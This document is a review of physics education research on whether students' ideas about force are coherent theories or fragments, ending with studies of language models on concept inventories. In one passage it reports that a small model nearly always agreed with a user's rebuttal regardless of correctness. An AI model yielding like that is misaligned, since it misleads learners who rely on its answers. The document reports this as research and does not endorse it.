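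About six minutes later, after some measurements, the students reached a worksheet question about what they had assumed. Kate now said the strips depended on "the speed at which the paper traveled through the tapper", and Beth agreed that they could depend on how fast someone had pulled the ribbon. Three minutes after that, Beth went back to the idea that shorter strips take less time, and Kate seemed to accept it. The group then thought about how the machine made the strips and again concluded that speed mattered. But as they turned back to erase their wrong answers, one of them decided that the first answer had been right.

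According to Frank and Scherr, the wrong answer persists because three ideas support one another: less distance means less time, bunched-up dots mean faster, and faster means less time. Everyday words link these ideas, since "short" can describe a length or a duration, and "faster" can refer to the speed of a car or the ticking of a clock. A student who starts from any of the three soon reaches the others. This makes diSessa's reliability priority concrete, because an idea stays active when the ideas it brings up lead back to it.

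The students' surroundings also helped. While the strips lay side by side in the middle of the table, everyone leaned in, pointed and compared lengths. When Kate picked one up and acted out how the cart had pulled it, the others looked at her and began to discuss motion. The students often changed posture within a couple of seconds of each other, so each person's attention helped hold the others'.

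Redish and Kuo report that several groups made the same switch from time to speed, so it was not unique to these four students. The explanation is less certain. Frank and Scherr present their work as theory development, and they leave open whether the links between ideas and the influence of people and objects act together or are competing explanations. An experiment could remove one possible cause at a time. For instance, if the wording matters, fewer students should make the mistake when the worksheet calls the strips "red" and "blue" instead of "short" and "long".

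### Could any result count against the account?

In a laboratory class on light, Veronica said it was obvious that the pattern on a screen would get narrower as two slits moved closer together. When her partner pointed out that their measurements showed the opposite, she immediately reversed her answer, now reasoning that a wider gap leaves more room for the light to interfere. Redish explains both answers by the same reasoning primitive, that more cause produces more effect, mapped onto the situation differently each time. But if the same primitive can produce either answer, identifying it does not let us predict which one a student will give.

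The same problem affects the account as a whole. Redish says that it can accommodate both stable ideas and ideas that change from minute to minute, and that epistemological framing can also be fluid or rigid. It is hard to think of a transcript that would not fit. He defends the account as a framework, a shared language and set of assumptions that researchers can use to build and compare more specific models. He compares it to the quantum theory of electrons and nuclei, which physicists can apply directly only to very simple systems and otherwise use to guide simplified models. The comparison is generous, because quantum theory gives exact predictions for hydrogen and the resources account has no similar case that it predicts exactly. But it reasonably implies that predictions should come from claims about particular students and tasks.

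Claims about epistemological framing can easily become circular. If a researcher decides that students are "making common sense" because they use p-prims, she cannot explain the p-prims by their epistemological framing. She needs separate evidence of what they think they are doing, which their posture might provide. In Frank and Scherr's recording, the students connected long strips with fast motion while they were sitting up and facing one another. One team could classify posture from silent video while another classified ideas from the transcript. If posture and ideas turned out to be unrelated across many groups, that would count against this part of the account.

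Scherr's research on relativity shows that we can at least observe the difference between passing and persistent ideas. She and her colleagues asked physics students, some of them graduates, in what order two volcanoes erupted, as judged from a passing spacecraft. Many answered as if events happen when their light reaches the observer. They easily corrected themselves once the question mentioned the light's travel time and prompted them to recall what "reference frame" means.

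The idea that two events are simultaneous either for everyone or for no one was much harder to change. In one problem, sparks jump at both ends of a moving train, at the same moment according to Alan on the ground. Beth is in the middle of the train, and a tape player at her feet starts only if the flash from the front reaches it first. Since she is moving towards that flash, the tape plays. Everyone must agree that it played, so for Beth the front spark came first. One group worked out that the tape plays but still insisted that the flashes reach Beth together. One student, Tony, said that a black hole then opens and God steps out to forbid it. Others sat in silence for half a minute or more. Redish would reserve the word "misconception" for ideas like this one, which are wrong, resist change and come up in many contexts.

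## Do students hold theories or fragments, and how could their answers show which?

The students who would not give up absolute simultaneity kept the idea across several problems, even when it led them into a contradiction, as we would expect if the idea were part of a theory. Some researchers think that most of beginners' ideas about motion are like this, so a student who explains a tossed ball by a fading force should explain a kicked football in the same way. According to the knowledge-in-pieces view, she will often switch to another explanation. These predictions are so different that the dispute looks easy to settle, and diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, found it hard to believe that both views had survived the evidence for so long.

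### What theory might a beginner have?

This research has favoured the theory view for most of its history, according to the review *An overview of conceptual change theories*. The best-known example is the impetus theory, which the psychologist Michael McCloskey attributed to beginners in 1983. In this theory, setting an object in motion gives it an internal force, or impetus, that keeps it moving. The impetus then fades, either by itself or because of outside influences, so the object slows down and stops.

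The fading upward force on a tossed ball fits this theory, and so do many answers about other moving objects. In a New Zealand study, more than half of a group aged 7 to 19 thought there was a force inside a golf ball in flight. A 13-year-old said, "The force from when he hit it is still in it."

The 14th-century philosopher Jean Buridan defended almost the same theory. Nersessian and Resnick compared medieval explanations of thrown and falling objects with students' explanations, and found that both could follow from the same few assumptions, such as that every motion needs a cause. If scholars once held these ideas as a theory, students might too. But the similarity is mostly limited to these kinds of motion. According to diSessa, the p-prims behind the impetus theory happen to work together in such cases but often don't in others.

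Stella Vosniadou's framework theory covers more of what children think, but makes weaker claims about how their ideas are organised. *The Changing Meanings of Force* (Ioannides and Vosniadou, 2002) describes a framework of basic presuppositions that children form from infancy onwards. Children presuppose, for example, that unsupported objects fall, that rest is natural and motion needs explaining, and that force and heat are properties of objects. They build more specific explanations within this framework. A child who assumes that everything unsupported falls down may conclude that people live on top of a pancake-shaped earth. Teaching can change the child's belief about the earth's shape more easily than the assumption behind it.

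Ioannides and Vosniadou use "theory" loosely, since they don't think children know they have one or can separate it from the evidence for it. When a science lesson conflicts with the framework, children usually add the new information without removing what it contradicts, which produces what Vosniadou calls synthetic models. Even so, the account is testable. If a framework guides how children understand the word "force", each child should answer questions about force fairly consistently.

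### 105 pupils in Thessaloniki

Ioannides and Vosniadou tested this prediction at a school in northern Greece. They interviewed 15 kindergarten children and 30 pupils from each of the fourth, sixth and ninth grades, for 20 to 25 minutes each. The 27 questions were about drawings of stones, balloons and other objects standing on the ground, perched on a hill, falling, flying through the air after being thrown, or staying still while a person pushed them. The researchers typically asked whether there was a force on the object, and why. Sometimes they asked for a comparison, such as between the forces on a falling stone and on a stone at rest.

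The researchers identified four basic meanings of "force" in the children's answers. Some children treated it as an internal property of big or heavy things, even at rest. Others treated it as something objects acquire when they start to move and lose when they stop. The third meaning was a push or pull by someone, and the fourth was gravity. The researchers also allowed for certain combinations, such as an internal force in objects at rest and an acquired one in moving objects. They then worked out how a child with each meaning should answer every set of questions and compared these predictions with each child's answers.

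The answers of 93 of the 105 pupils (88.6%) fitted a single meaning of force or one of the permitted combinations. Nearly half of the kindergarten children relied on internal force alone, but none of the ninth-graders did. Acquired force was the most common meaning among the sixth-graders. The answers of all 30 ninth-graders fitted a category, and most combined acquired force with pushes and pulls or with gravity. Framework theory predicts this pattern if lessons add to old ideas without replacing them.

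The pupils had many opportunities to contradict themselves, so the result is impressive. But the researchers took some of the meanings from the same answers they then used to test those meanings. They expected to find pupils who thought of force only as gravity and found none, so they created a category called "gravity and other", which included 20 pupils. A category that allows several forces can also fit a pupil who keeps switching between them.

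### An American repetition

Vosniadou encouraged diSessa to run a similar study in the United States. DiSessa, Gillespie and Esterly interviewed 30 students from preschool to high school, none of whom reported any lessons on force. They condensed the Greek questions into ten sets, each with two situations and a comparison. They expected much the same results as the Greek team, and planned to use further questions to show that the meanings of force did not hold in other situations.

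Only 5 of the 30 pupils fitted one of the Greek meanings on all ten sets, and all five fitted "gravity and other". The researchers then allowed two misses out of ten and left out the preschoolers, who did not seem to take the interview entirely seriously and gave "little lobsters" as one explanation for the forces. Even so, only 10 of the remaining 21 pupils fitted any meaning, and nine of those fitted "gravity and other".

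DiSessa and colleagues considered whether their own method had made the answers less consistent, because they had asked about "force" in some questions and about a "push or pull" in others. But when one question came up in both wordings, only 2 of the 21 pupils changed their answer, and four changed their answer when the wording was identical. The scoring should also have made the answers look more consistent, because it counted only which forces the pupils named and how large they said the forces were, not their reasons.

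The American pupils might also have had consistent meanings that were missing from the Greek list. To find out, the researchers compared each pupil's answers with every other pupil's. If the pupils had shared seven meanings, at least 39 pairs should have matched on eight or more of the ten sets, even if a tenth of the pupils fitted no meaning. Only 11 pairs did, which suggests 15 to 20 different patterns among the 30 pupils. Still, the pupils were not guessing, because random answers would almost never produce even one matching pair.

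### How much must a claim of coherence cover?

Even a successful replication would have shown only that pupils are consistent about stones that stand, fall, fly or get pushed. DiSessa and colleagues set two requirements for anyone who claims that students have a coherent theory. The first, contextuality, is to state the range of situations the theory should cover and test it across that range. The second, specification, is to describe the theory in enough detail that a change in the student's thinking would be detectable.

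For a concept such as force, they list five things to specify: when a force exists, roughly how large it is, what kind of thing it is, how several forces combine, and what a force causes. A physicist can specify all five, for example that forces combine by vector addition and that a net force causes acceleration. The Greek study dealt mostly with when forces exist and to some extent with their size. Two pupils could agree that there is a force on a flying stone but disagree about the other four things.

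The American team also asked about situations and aspects of force that the Greek study had left out. In one pair of situations, a ball whirled on the end of a string and another ran around inside a circular tube. The two cases are equivalent in Newtonian physics, and they don't differ in size, weight or stability, the features that matter for the Greek study's meanings of force. Yet 12 of 18 school-age pupils said the forces were different. Those who said one force was larger always chose the string.

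In another pair, a big block leaned on a small one, and then a small block leaned on a big one. By Newton's third law, the blocks push on each other equally hard in both cases. But 13 of 19 pupils changed their answer depending on which block was leaning. The researchers had classed eight pupils in this group as "gravity and other", but those eight gave seven different patterns of answers, so they are very unlikely to have shared one meaning of force.

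Some answers expressed ideas about force that the Greek list doesn't include. After the interviewer struck a bell, 11 of 20 school-age pupils said there was a force, usually the vibration. Several described it as spreading outwards from the bell by itself. But in the Greek account, all the meanings of force share the presupposition that it is a property of an object.

In the questions about what a force causes, everyone, including the preschoolers, said that a block moves in the direction of a push. The interviewer also showed them a yo-yo and asked which way it would go if someone gently pulled the string. All six high-school students said that it would roll away from the pull, as did five of the six middle-school pupils but only three of the eight elementary pupils. The yo-yo actually rolls towards the pull. DiSessa and colleagues think the older pupils had learned that a pull makes round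 things spin, and applied the idea to a case where it gave the wrong answer.

A defender of the theory view could accept these results and say that a framework sets only the outlines of a child's thinking and leaves details like bells and yo-yos open. The American team replies that someone has to show which aspects are details, because students must learn all five aspects to understand Newton. That is a good reason to want a fuller theory, but it doesn't show that a child with consistent views on stones lacks a coherent view of them. The failed replication is better evidence on that question.

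The string and the tube are another case in which a physicist decides which situations count as the same. DiSessa and colleagues add that beginners group things that physicists separate, such as the balance of a pair of scales and the balance of a person's karma. Some preschoolers thought that a block's colour affected the forces on it, so they saw differences between situations that the researchers considered identical. Because there is no neutral way to count situations, there is no neutral way to measure how fragmented someone's ideas are.

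Michael Ranney partly avoided this problem by asking people to judge for themselves whether situations were similar. In a 1987 study, people predicted the paths of a pendulum bob released in mid-swing and a trapeze artist who lets go in mid-swing. Only 20% gave matching predictions. Even among people who called the situations "fundamentally similar", only 31% of the paths drawn matched. If they meant that the bob and the artist should move alike, they were inconsistent by their own standard. But they may have had a looser similarity in mind, since a trapeze artist, unlike a bob, can move her body in the air.

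Ranney's test concerned predictions, and people may be more consistent when they explain. In 1992 Anderson and colleagues varied features such as mass and speed in tasks like McCloskey's. Students' predictions changed considerably with these features, but their explanations stayed fairly consistent. Students may have something like a theory that they use to explain events but not to predict them. Or the same few explanations may be vague enough to fit many different predictions.

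### Why did the Greek and American results differ?

The Greek and American results might have differed because the two teams scored answers differently. Ozdemir and Clark interviewed 32 Turkish pupils for *Knowledge Structure Coherence in Turkish Students' Understanding of Force* (2009) and scored their answers by both teams' methods. The pupils' consistency fell between the Greek and American results, closer to the American, and the scoring method did not seem to explain the gap. Clark, D'Angelo and Schleigh reached the same conclusion about scoring in a 2011 study of 201 pupils from Mexico, China, the Philippines, Turkey and the United States.

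Clark, Menekse and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence*, then combined the data from the 78 Turkish pupils in these two studies, rescoring the older interviews so that the same people had scored both groups. About 10% of the pupils kept to one meaning on all ten question sets, and about 55% did so on at least eight. These figures are much closer to diSessa's than to the Greek ones, but they do not come from a new sample. The few independent studies have similar findings. The Turkish article *Ogrencilerin kuvvet kavramina iliskin bilgi yapilarinin bir analizi* describes pupils with several inconsistent meanings of force, and concludes that their ideas are closer to knowledge in pieces.

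Language could be part of the explanation. The Greek word for force, *dynamis*, also means strength or power in everyday speech. A young Greek child who says a big stone has *dynamis* may mean only that it is strong. English speakers also use "force" for the police and for making someone do something. All these studies asked about the word, so they may have measured how people use it as well as how they think things move. Clark and colleagues recommend asking pupils instead what will happen to a stone and why, so that the interviewer doesn't have to mention force.

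Results also differed between American schools, so language can't be the whole explanation. In Turkey, which has a national curriculum, pupils from two very different cities gave similar results. Clark and colleagues therefore suspect that schooling accounts for much of the variation. In their Turkish sample, the share of pupils who kept to one meaning on at least eight sets rose from 27% in preschool to 74% in high school, scored by the Greek method. Some of this rise may not be real, since older pupils more often fell into "gravity and other". Schooling also can't easily explain the differences between countries that were largest among the youngest children. Clark and colleagues think language and culture are more likely causes of these differences.

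The questioning itself may break up coherent answers, which was also a worry about J's interviews. DiSessa and colleagues raise this objection to their own result. The Greek team expected simple, direct answers, whereas the American interviewers may have given pupils more time to reconsider, or unintentionally guided them, and so brought out ideas that would not have come up in a faster interview. DiSessa and colleagues think the pace probably mattered, but find it implausible that it could explain such a large difference.

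Other evidence supports their reply. The students in Montreal who took the FCI twice changed many of their answers without an interviewer to unsettle them. And if a neutral question is enough to make a student replace an idea, as it was for J, the student held that idea less firmly than the theory view suggests. But none of these studies varied only the questioning. Researchers could do so by randomly assigning pupils to a brief or a long interview on the same ten sets.

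Both sides have since become more moderate. In 2013 Vosniadou and Skopeliti described a framework theory as "a very skeletal structure that imposes only some general constraints", so explanations can vary with the situation. diSessa and colleagues deny that p-prims are a random jumble and say that some apply very widely. They also limit knowledge in pieces mainly to subjects where people have rich everyday experience, such as pushing and lifting. Nobody has comparable experience of the shape of the earth, so children may well have coherent models of it. In evolutionary biology, Samarapungavan and Wiers found that about 80% of the people they interviewed applied one explanatory framework consistently.

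According to Clark and colleagues, both accounts now predict a mixture of coherence and fragmentation. They still differ on which ideas most influence the others, and on how stable patterns of thinking form and change. The skeletal framework that allows this agreement is harder to test than the 2002 version, because it rules out fewer answers.

### Two classes with the same score

Interviewing every student in a large class takes too long, so teachers usually rely on test scores, which can hide how students got them. Steinberg and Sabella gave engineering students two questions about an object moving vertically at constant speed, which means the upward and downward forces on it must be equal. When the object was a metal sphere on a platform, 90% answered correctly. When it was a lift on a cable, only 54% did, so at least 36% must have got the sphere right and the lift wrong.

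In *Model Analysis*, Bao and Redish offer a way to measure the switching. They use "model" to mean a way of reasoning about one physics concept. For force and motion, they use three models: the Newtonian one, in which an object can move without a force in its direction of motion; a common incorrect one, in which there is always such a force; and a third category for all other answers. Researchers first identify the models through interviews, then decide which model each option on a multiple-choice test represents.

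Suppose a student answers m questions about one concept, and nᵢ of her answers fit model i. The share that fits model i is qᵢ = nᵢ/m. Bao and Redish represent her by a vector whose entries are the square roots of these shares: u = (√q₁, √q₂, …). The shares add up to 1, so the vector always has length 1.

They then multiply each student's vector by itself to form a table of numbers called an outer product. The entry in row i and column j is √qᵢ × √qⱼ. On the diagonal, where i = j, this is simply the share of answers that fit model i. Off the diagonal, the entry is zero unless the student used both models. The class matrix D is the average of these tables over all N students:

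D = (1/N) Σ u uᵀ

An example with two hypothetical classes shows what this adds to a score. Every question has a Newtonian option and one incorrect option, and both classes score 50%. In the divided class, half the students always use the Newtonian model and the other half never do. In the mixed class, every student uses it on half the questions. The square root of 0.5 is about 0.71.

| | Divided class | Mixed class |
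|---|---|---|
| Students' vectors | (1, 0) for half, (0, 1) for half | (0.71, 0.71) for everyone |
| Class matrix, first row | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Class matrix, second row | 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Eigenvalues | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |

The diagonal entries are the same, since half the answers in each class are Newtonian. The off-diagonal entries differ because only the students in the mixed class use both models.

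The eigenvalues summarise this difference. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that keeps its direction when the matrix acts on it, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it stretches. Here the eigenvalue also shows how well the eigenvector represents the class, because it is the average, over all students, of the squared dot product between the student's vector and the eigenvector. In the mixed class, (0.71, 0.71) matches every student's vector exactly, so its eigenvalue is 1 and the other eigenvector's is 0. In the divided class, (1, 0) matches half of the students' vectors exactly and has a dot product of 0 with the rest, so its eigenvalue is 0.5.

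A teacher would want to treat these classes differently, because half of the students in the divided class may never have used the Newtonian model, while everyone in the mixed class can use it but needs to learn when it applies. Factor analysis is a standard method for finding questions that students tend to get right or wrong together. It may show no pattern in the mixed class, because each student gets a different half of the questions right.

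### What the matrix leaves open

Bao and Redish applied the method to 778 students in 14 introductory classes at the University of Maryland, using five FCI questions, including the one about the tossed ball. Before teaching, about 27% of answers fitted the Newtonian model and 69% fitted the common incorrect one. The shares were 46% and 50% after traditional teaching, and 66% and 31% after teaching that replaced one hour a week of problem-solving with guided group work.

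The main eigenvector for the traditional classes had nearly equal entries for the two models, 0.67 and 0.73. Bao and Redish conclude that most of these students were mixing the models, but when two models have equal shares, the eigenvector's entries are equal even if only a few students mix them. The off-diagonal entry measures how much students mix the models. It was 0.25, but would have been √(0.46 × 0.50), or about 0.48, if every student had mixed them in the same proportions as the class.

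An off-diagonal entry of 0.25 could mean that half of the students mixed the models evenly and the other half not at all. It could also mean that no student departed from their usual model on more than one of the five questions. Because of the square roots, a student who departs once has an entry of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, close to the 0.5 of a student who mixes evenly. If about five students in eight departed once and the rest were perfectly consistent, the average would again be 0.25. Bao and Redish recommend looking at individual students' vectors when the largest eigenvalue of a mixed class is below about 0.65. Here it was 0.74, but we would still need the individual vectors to tell these possibilities apart.

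Even a student's own vector doesn't show why she switches between models. One student might choose between two models at random, while another might always use the Newtonian model for falling objects and never for rising ones. If half of the questions are about falling objects, both students can end up with the vector (0.71, 0.71). Asking the same questions again would help distinguish them, because only the second student should repeat her answers.

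The result also depends on the choice of questions. A test with more questions about falling objects would make the second student look more Newtonian even if her thinking hadn't changed, so Bao and Redish treat the vector as a description of the student and the particular test together. They also assume that each answer shows which model the student used, although students sometimes choose the right option for a wrong reason.

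Researchers have to know the models before they start, and an unfamiliar way of reasoning ends up in the third category. Wells and colleagues started from the answers instead, using 3,956 FMCE tests taken before teaching and 3,719 taken after. They linked wrong answers that the same students tended to choose, then had a computer search for groups of closely linked answers. When they kept only wrong answers that at least 20% of students had chosen, the groups corresponded to just four misconceptions. With a threshold of 5% or 10%, they found many complex groups. So a few widespread misconceptions stand out partly because the stricter threshold removes the less common answers.

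## Do language models make students' mistakes in physics?

Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, physics education researchers were giving it the FCI. At the time, it ran on GPT-3.5. For *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions*, Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt typed in the questions, described the diagrams in words and repeated the test several times. ChatGPT averaged 51%, below the 60% that physics teachers often treat as the start of Newtonian thinking.

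ChatGPT's results varied widely by topic. It scored 88% on Newton's third law, but only 23% on kinematics (the description of motion without its causes) and 19% on Newton's second law. In a question about a truck hitting a small car, it correctly said that the two push on each other equally hard, while many students think the truck pushes harder. But the usual phrase for the third law, "equal and opposite", is nearly the answer to that question, so a model can get it right by repeating the phrase.

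Some of ChatGPT's mistakes did look like students' mistakes. In one question, a hockey puck slides across ice and gets a kick at right angles to its path. Speeds at right angles combine by Pythagoras's theorem, so 3 m/s and 4 m/s make 5 m/s. ChatGPT instead added the two speeds, which would give 7 m/s. Wheeler and colleagues say students tend to do this too. In another reply, ChatGPT treated the brief kick as a lasting force that bends the puck's path into a curve.

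ChatGPT often stated the right principle and then misapplied it. In one FCI question, a rocket drifts through space until its engine starts to push it at a right angle to its path. The engine keeps pushing in the same direction, so the rocket speeds up. ChatGPT answered that the rocket would move in a circle at constant speed. That would be right for a satellite in a circular orbit, because gravity changes direction as the satellite moves, staying at a right angle to its motion.

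Wheeler and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT mistook the question for another common type of rocket question. If so, the mistake resembles the use of a p-prim, because features of the scenario brought up an idea that works elsewhere. But the idea seems to come from a type of physics problem rather than a general intuition about pushing. The rocket answer is only suggestive without a comparison, such as the same question about a fan-driven sledge on ice. If ChatGPT no longer predicted a circle, the word "rocket" had probably cued the idea.

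### Newer models on an old test

Scores on the FCI soon rose. In *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4*, West (2023) found that GPT-4 performed close to the level of an expert, with a few notable exceptions. In *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT*, Kieser, Wulff and colleagues (2023) measured a score above 80%. In *Assessing AI's problem solving in physics*, Aldazharova, Issayeva and colleagues (2024) again found GPT-4 strong on Newton's third law, although some of its errors still resembled the impetus theory.

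Kieser and colleagues also told GPT-4 to answer as a student with a particular preconception would, so those replies don't show how it would answer on its own. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) instead trained models on ten student misconceptions at once. The models learned to reproduce each one, and their ability to solve problems correctly stayed stable. A model that can imitate a student's mistake might therefore never make it when answering normally.

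High scores on the FCI are also hard to interpret, because its questions and answers are probably in the models' training text. But memorising the answer key can't explain all the results. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 FCI questions, 100 times each, and let it reply only with a letter. It was right 76% of the time. It got eleven questions right in every run and three wrong in every run, and on two of those three it chose the same wrong option all 100 times.

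Pictures may explain many of these failures. *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025) classes 11 of the 30 questions as impossible to solve without the picture. The model it tested, GPT-4o, typically did poorly on questions like these, and its wrong answers clustered on particular distractors. Polverini and Gregorcic (2025), in *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks*, gave 15 models 102 physics questions with images. They noticed that a model tends to answer a given question either correctly or with the same wrong option every time.

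### A test that was not online

To rule out memorised answers, researchers need questions that no model has seen. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on a new set of 21 multiple-choice questions about relative motion, such as how fast a drone flies as seen from a moving boat. The tests took place in December 2025 and January 2026, when neither the questions nor the answers were online. Each model received a screenshot of each question 30 times, always in a new conversation. The paper compares the 1,890 replies with the answers of 267 first-year physics students at the University of Trento, who had taken the test after instruction.

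Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89%, GPT-5.2 73% and the students 62%. The comparison between models is unfair because the Gemini models had an extra reasoning stage on by default, while the researchers switched it off for GPT-5.2. They did this because OpenAI does not let users set the temperature with reasoning on. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 scored 85% or 86%. The models could not have memorised these questions, but any textbook covers the physics, and similar problems in the training text may have helped.

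The researchers asked the models to describe the picture, then work through the physics, then choose a letter. This let them look for three kinds of error in each reply: a wrong description of the picture (a visual error), wrong physics (a reasoning error), and a final answer that doesn't follow from what the model has just written (a coordination error). Two researchers coded the same 180 replies and agreed on 538 of 540 judgements. One person coded the rest.

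All of Gemini 3 Flash's errors were visual, and so were most of Gemini 3 Pro's. GPT-5.2 without reasoning made all three kinds of error. In one question, an observer on an accelerating train watches an apple fall from a tree. GPT-5.2 correctly explained why the observer would see the apple move in a straight line, but then called this projectile motion and concluded that the path must be a parabola. The familiar link between projectiles and parabolas apparently overrode its correct explanation. This is close to what diSessa describes in students, but GPT-5.2 made only one coordination error on this question in 30 runs.

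### A drone, a boat and the word "comoving"

GPT-5.2 did worst on the question about the drone. The drone flies at right angles to the boat's direction of travel, so it always moves faster relative to the boat than relative to the ground. For example, if the drone moves at 4 m/s and the boat at 3 m/s relative to the ground, someone on the boat sees the drone move at 5 m/s. About 84% of the students answered correctly. In all 30 runs, GPT-5.2 answered that the two speeds of the drone couldn't be compared without knowing how fast the drone and the boat were moving.

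GPT-5.2 had read the drone as flying partly in the boat's direction, because the path looks diagonal in the perspective drawing. For a drone flying that way, the answer would depend on the speeds. Tufino and colleagues therefore count all 30 replies as correct physics applied to a misread picture. Their coding covers only what the model wrote, so it can't prove that the picture caused the error. Someone could test this by describing the drone's path in words, as Wheeler and colleagues did with the FCI's diagrams.

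On the same question, Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in 40% of runs, chose the same distractor as GPT-5.2 in 40% and chose another distractor in 20%. In two-thirds of the runs with that other distractor, it misread the picture and also assumed that boats are generally slower than drones, which the question did not say. The scenario seems to have brought up an everyday idea that affected the answer, but in only about four replies.

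Another of GPT-5.2's failures came from a single word. The question is about a body's acceleration in its own frame of reference, which moves with the body. That acceleration is zero, because the body never moves relative to itself. The English translation called the frame "comoving", and GPT-5.2 without reasoning was right in 1 run out of 30 (3%). With "attached" instead of "comoving", it was right in 80% of runs. Both Gemini models were right every time with either word.

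GPT-5.2's explanations suggest why the word "comoving" mattered. In some treatments of special relativity, a comoving frame matches the body's velocity only for an instant, and the body can accelerate relative to it. GPT-5.2 often understood the word this way. For a reader who knows this technical meaning, the question changes with the wording, so the change of answer is not a clear framing effect. The word explains most of the errors but not all, because GPT-5.2 sometimes gave the body's acceleration as seen from outside even when the question used "attached" instead.

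Tufino and colleagues then turned on reasoning in GPT-5.2 to see which errors it would remove. The table's second column shows the main kind of error in the runs without reasoning.

| Question | Main error | No reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum in free fall | Physics | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Orbital motion | Physics | 43% | 97% | 93% |
| Water in a container on a smooth slope | Picture | 7% | 60% | 90% |
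| Drone and boat | Picture | 0% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Average of all 21 questions | | 73% | 85% | 86% |

Tufino and colleagues conclude that reasoning corrects wrong physics but can't make up for a misread picture. The question about water does not fit this conclusion well. They coded the models' errors on it as mainly visual, yet reasoning raised the score from 7% to 90%. Perhaps a longer reply gives the model a chance to describe the picture again, or perhaps some of the errors coded as visual were partly about physics.

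The pendulum question is this study's best example of unsettled physics. A pendulum with a rigid rod is swinging when the whole apparatus starts to fall freely. For someone falling with it, gravity no longer has any effect, so the bob moves in a circle at constant speed. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 gave this answer in 60% of runs. In the other 40%, it said that the circular motion could not last and that the bob would move in a straight line, but then chose "parabolic motion" as the closest option. Every run used the same question, and GPT-5.2 described the picture correctly each time, so neither an ambiguous word nor a misread picture explains the difference. An unsure student might switch in the same way, although only about 31% of the students answered this question correctly.

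### Do models choose the same wrong answers as students?

When a model made mistakes on a question, it usually chose the same wrong option, whereas the students' wrong answers were more spread out. The researchers measured the spread with Shannon entropy, which is zero when every answer is the same and highest when all options are chosen equally often. Across the 21 questions, each model's answers were significantly less spread out than the students'. This comparison includes the many questions that the models always got right, for which their entropy is zero.

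The models' most common wrong answers also often differed from the students'. GPT-5.2 without reasoning made mistakes on 11 questions, counting the version with "attached". Its most common wrong answer matched the students' on only four of them, close to what chance would produce. It never matched on the seven questions where the model chose one distractor in more than a fifth of its runs. On the question about water on a smooth slope, for example, GPT-5.2 chose option E in 93% of runs, while the students' most common wrong answer was A.

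The difference in spread is harder to interpret, because the researchers compared 267 people who each answered once with one model that answered 30 times. A class of students with firm but different ideas would also give widely spread answers. It would be better to compare one model with one student who answers repeatedly. The students in Montreal who took the FCI twice had a 57% chance of repeating the same wrong answer. GPT-5.1 repeated two of its wrong answers in all 100 runs, but on some other questions its answers split between two or three options. A student may also remember the first test or think about it afterwards, while a model in a new conversation has no access to its earlier answers.

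The mismatch may also come from language. The students took the test in Italian and the models in English, and the word "comoving" shows how much a translation can matter. The choice of test matters too, because its drawings of slopes and moving objects are unusually hard for models to read. On a test without pictures, the models would make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their mistakes might be about physics. Tufino and colleagues treat the comparison with students as exploratory for reasons like these.

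### Why thirty identical answers don't show a consistent idea

To test whether one idea lies behind a model's answers, we need to ask about the same physics in different scenarios. Suppose a model's output always states that only gravity acts on a ball in flight, and always states that two forces act on a juggler's club in flight. These answers contradict each other, but repeating the ball question would never reveal this, because every run uses the same text.

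How often a model repeats an answer also depends on the temperature, since a lower setting can make answers more stable without changing the model's weights or the question. Tufino and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, and Deutsch and Oca used 1.0, so some chance remained in both studies. Even so, 30 or 100 identical replies show only that one version of a question reliably produces one answer.

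A model's answers can also vary from run to run and still follow a consistent pattern. For example, it might answer "gravity alone" in 70% of runs whether the question is about a ball or a club. Single answers to the two versions could then differ even though the scenario had no effect. To detect an effect of the scenario, researchers have to ask each version several times and compare the distributions of answers.

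### A basketball and a solid sphere

The clearest evidence that a scenario can cue a physics idea in a model comes from a problem about an object on a ramp. Widenhorn, Sissons and Dunlap (2024), in *Analyzing the responses of GPT-4 to permutations of a standard mechanics problem*, varied the object, the verb and the description of the ramp. GPT-4 had to decide whether the object would roll or slide. It chose rolling much less often for a basketball than for a "solid sphere", although both would normally roll. Textbooks often use solid spheres in problems about rolling, so the phrase may have led GPT-4 to treat the problem as one of these.

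*Descending an inclined plane with a large language model* (Dunlap, Sissons and Widenhorn, 2025) compares GPT-4 with twenty introductory physics students. Both were inconsistent about rolling and sliding, but in different ways. Dunlap and colleagues conclude that technical terms may affect the model and students differently. GPT-4 also rarely stated its assumptions and generally didn't point out conflicting information in a problem.

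A later study shows what newer models could do once someone mentioned rolling. In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026) asked how fast a basketball moves at the bottom of a wooden ramp 1 m high. The speed is v = √(2gh/(1 + k)), where h is the height and k depends on how the ball moves and how its mass is distributed. If the ball slides without friction, k = 0 and the speed is 4.4 m/s. If it rolls, some of the energy goes into spinning, so the speed is only 3.7 m/s for a solid ball (k = 2/5) and 3.4 m/s for a hollow one (k = 2/3). A real basketball is hollow and rolls, so 3.4 m/s is the best of the three answers.

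GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, and GPT-5-mini on its lowest reasoning setting each chose sliding in all 40 runs. The researchers then gave each model an invented conversation in which it had already argued for one option and the user argued for another. GPT-5-mini chose the hollow ball whenever either side had argued for it. When the choice was between sliding and a solid ball, it always chose the solid ball. GPT-4.1-nano nearly always agreed with the user.

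The two models gave identical first answers, but their later answers differed as much as J's and K's did. GPT-5-mini apparently had what it needed to recognise the better answer but did not use it unprompted. The invented conversation contained worked arguments, so it may also have supplied some of what was missing. On the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5-mini chose the hollow ball in all 40 runs without any conversation. This supports the view that the model could already use something relevant but did not do so when first given the problem.

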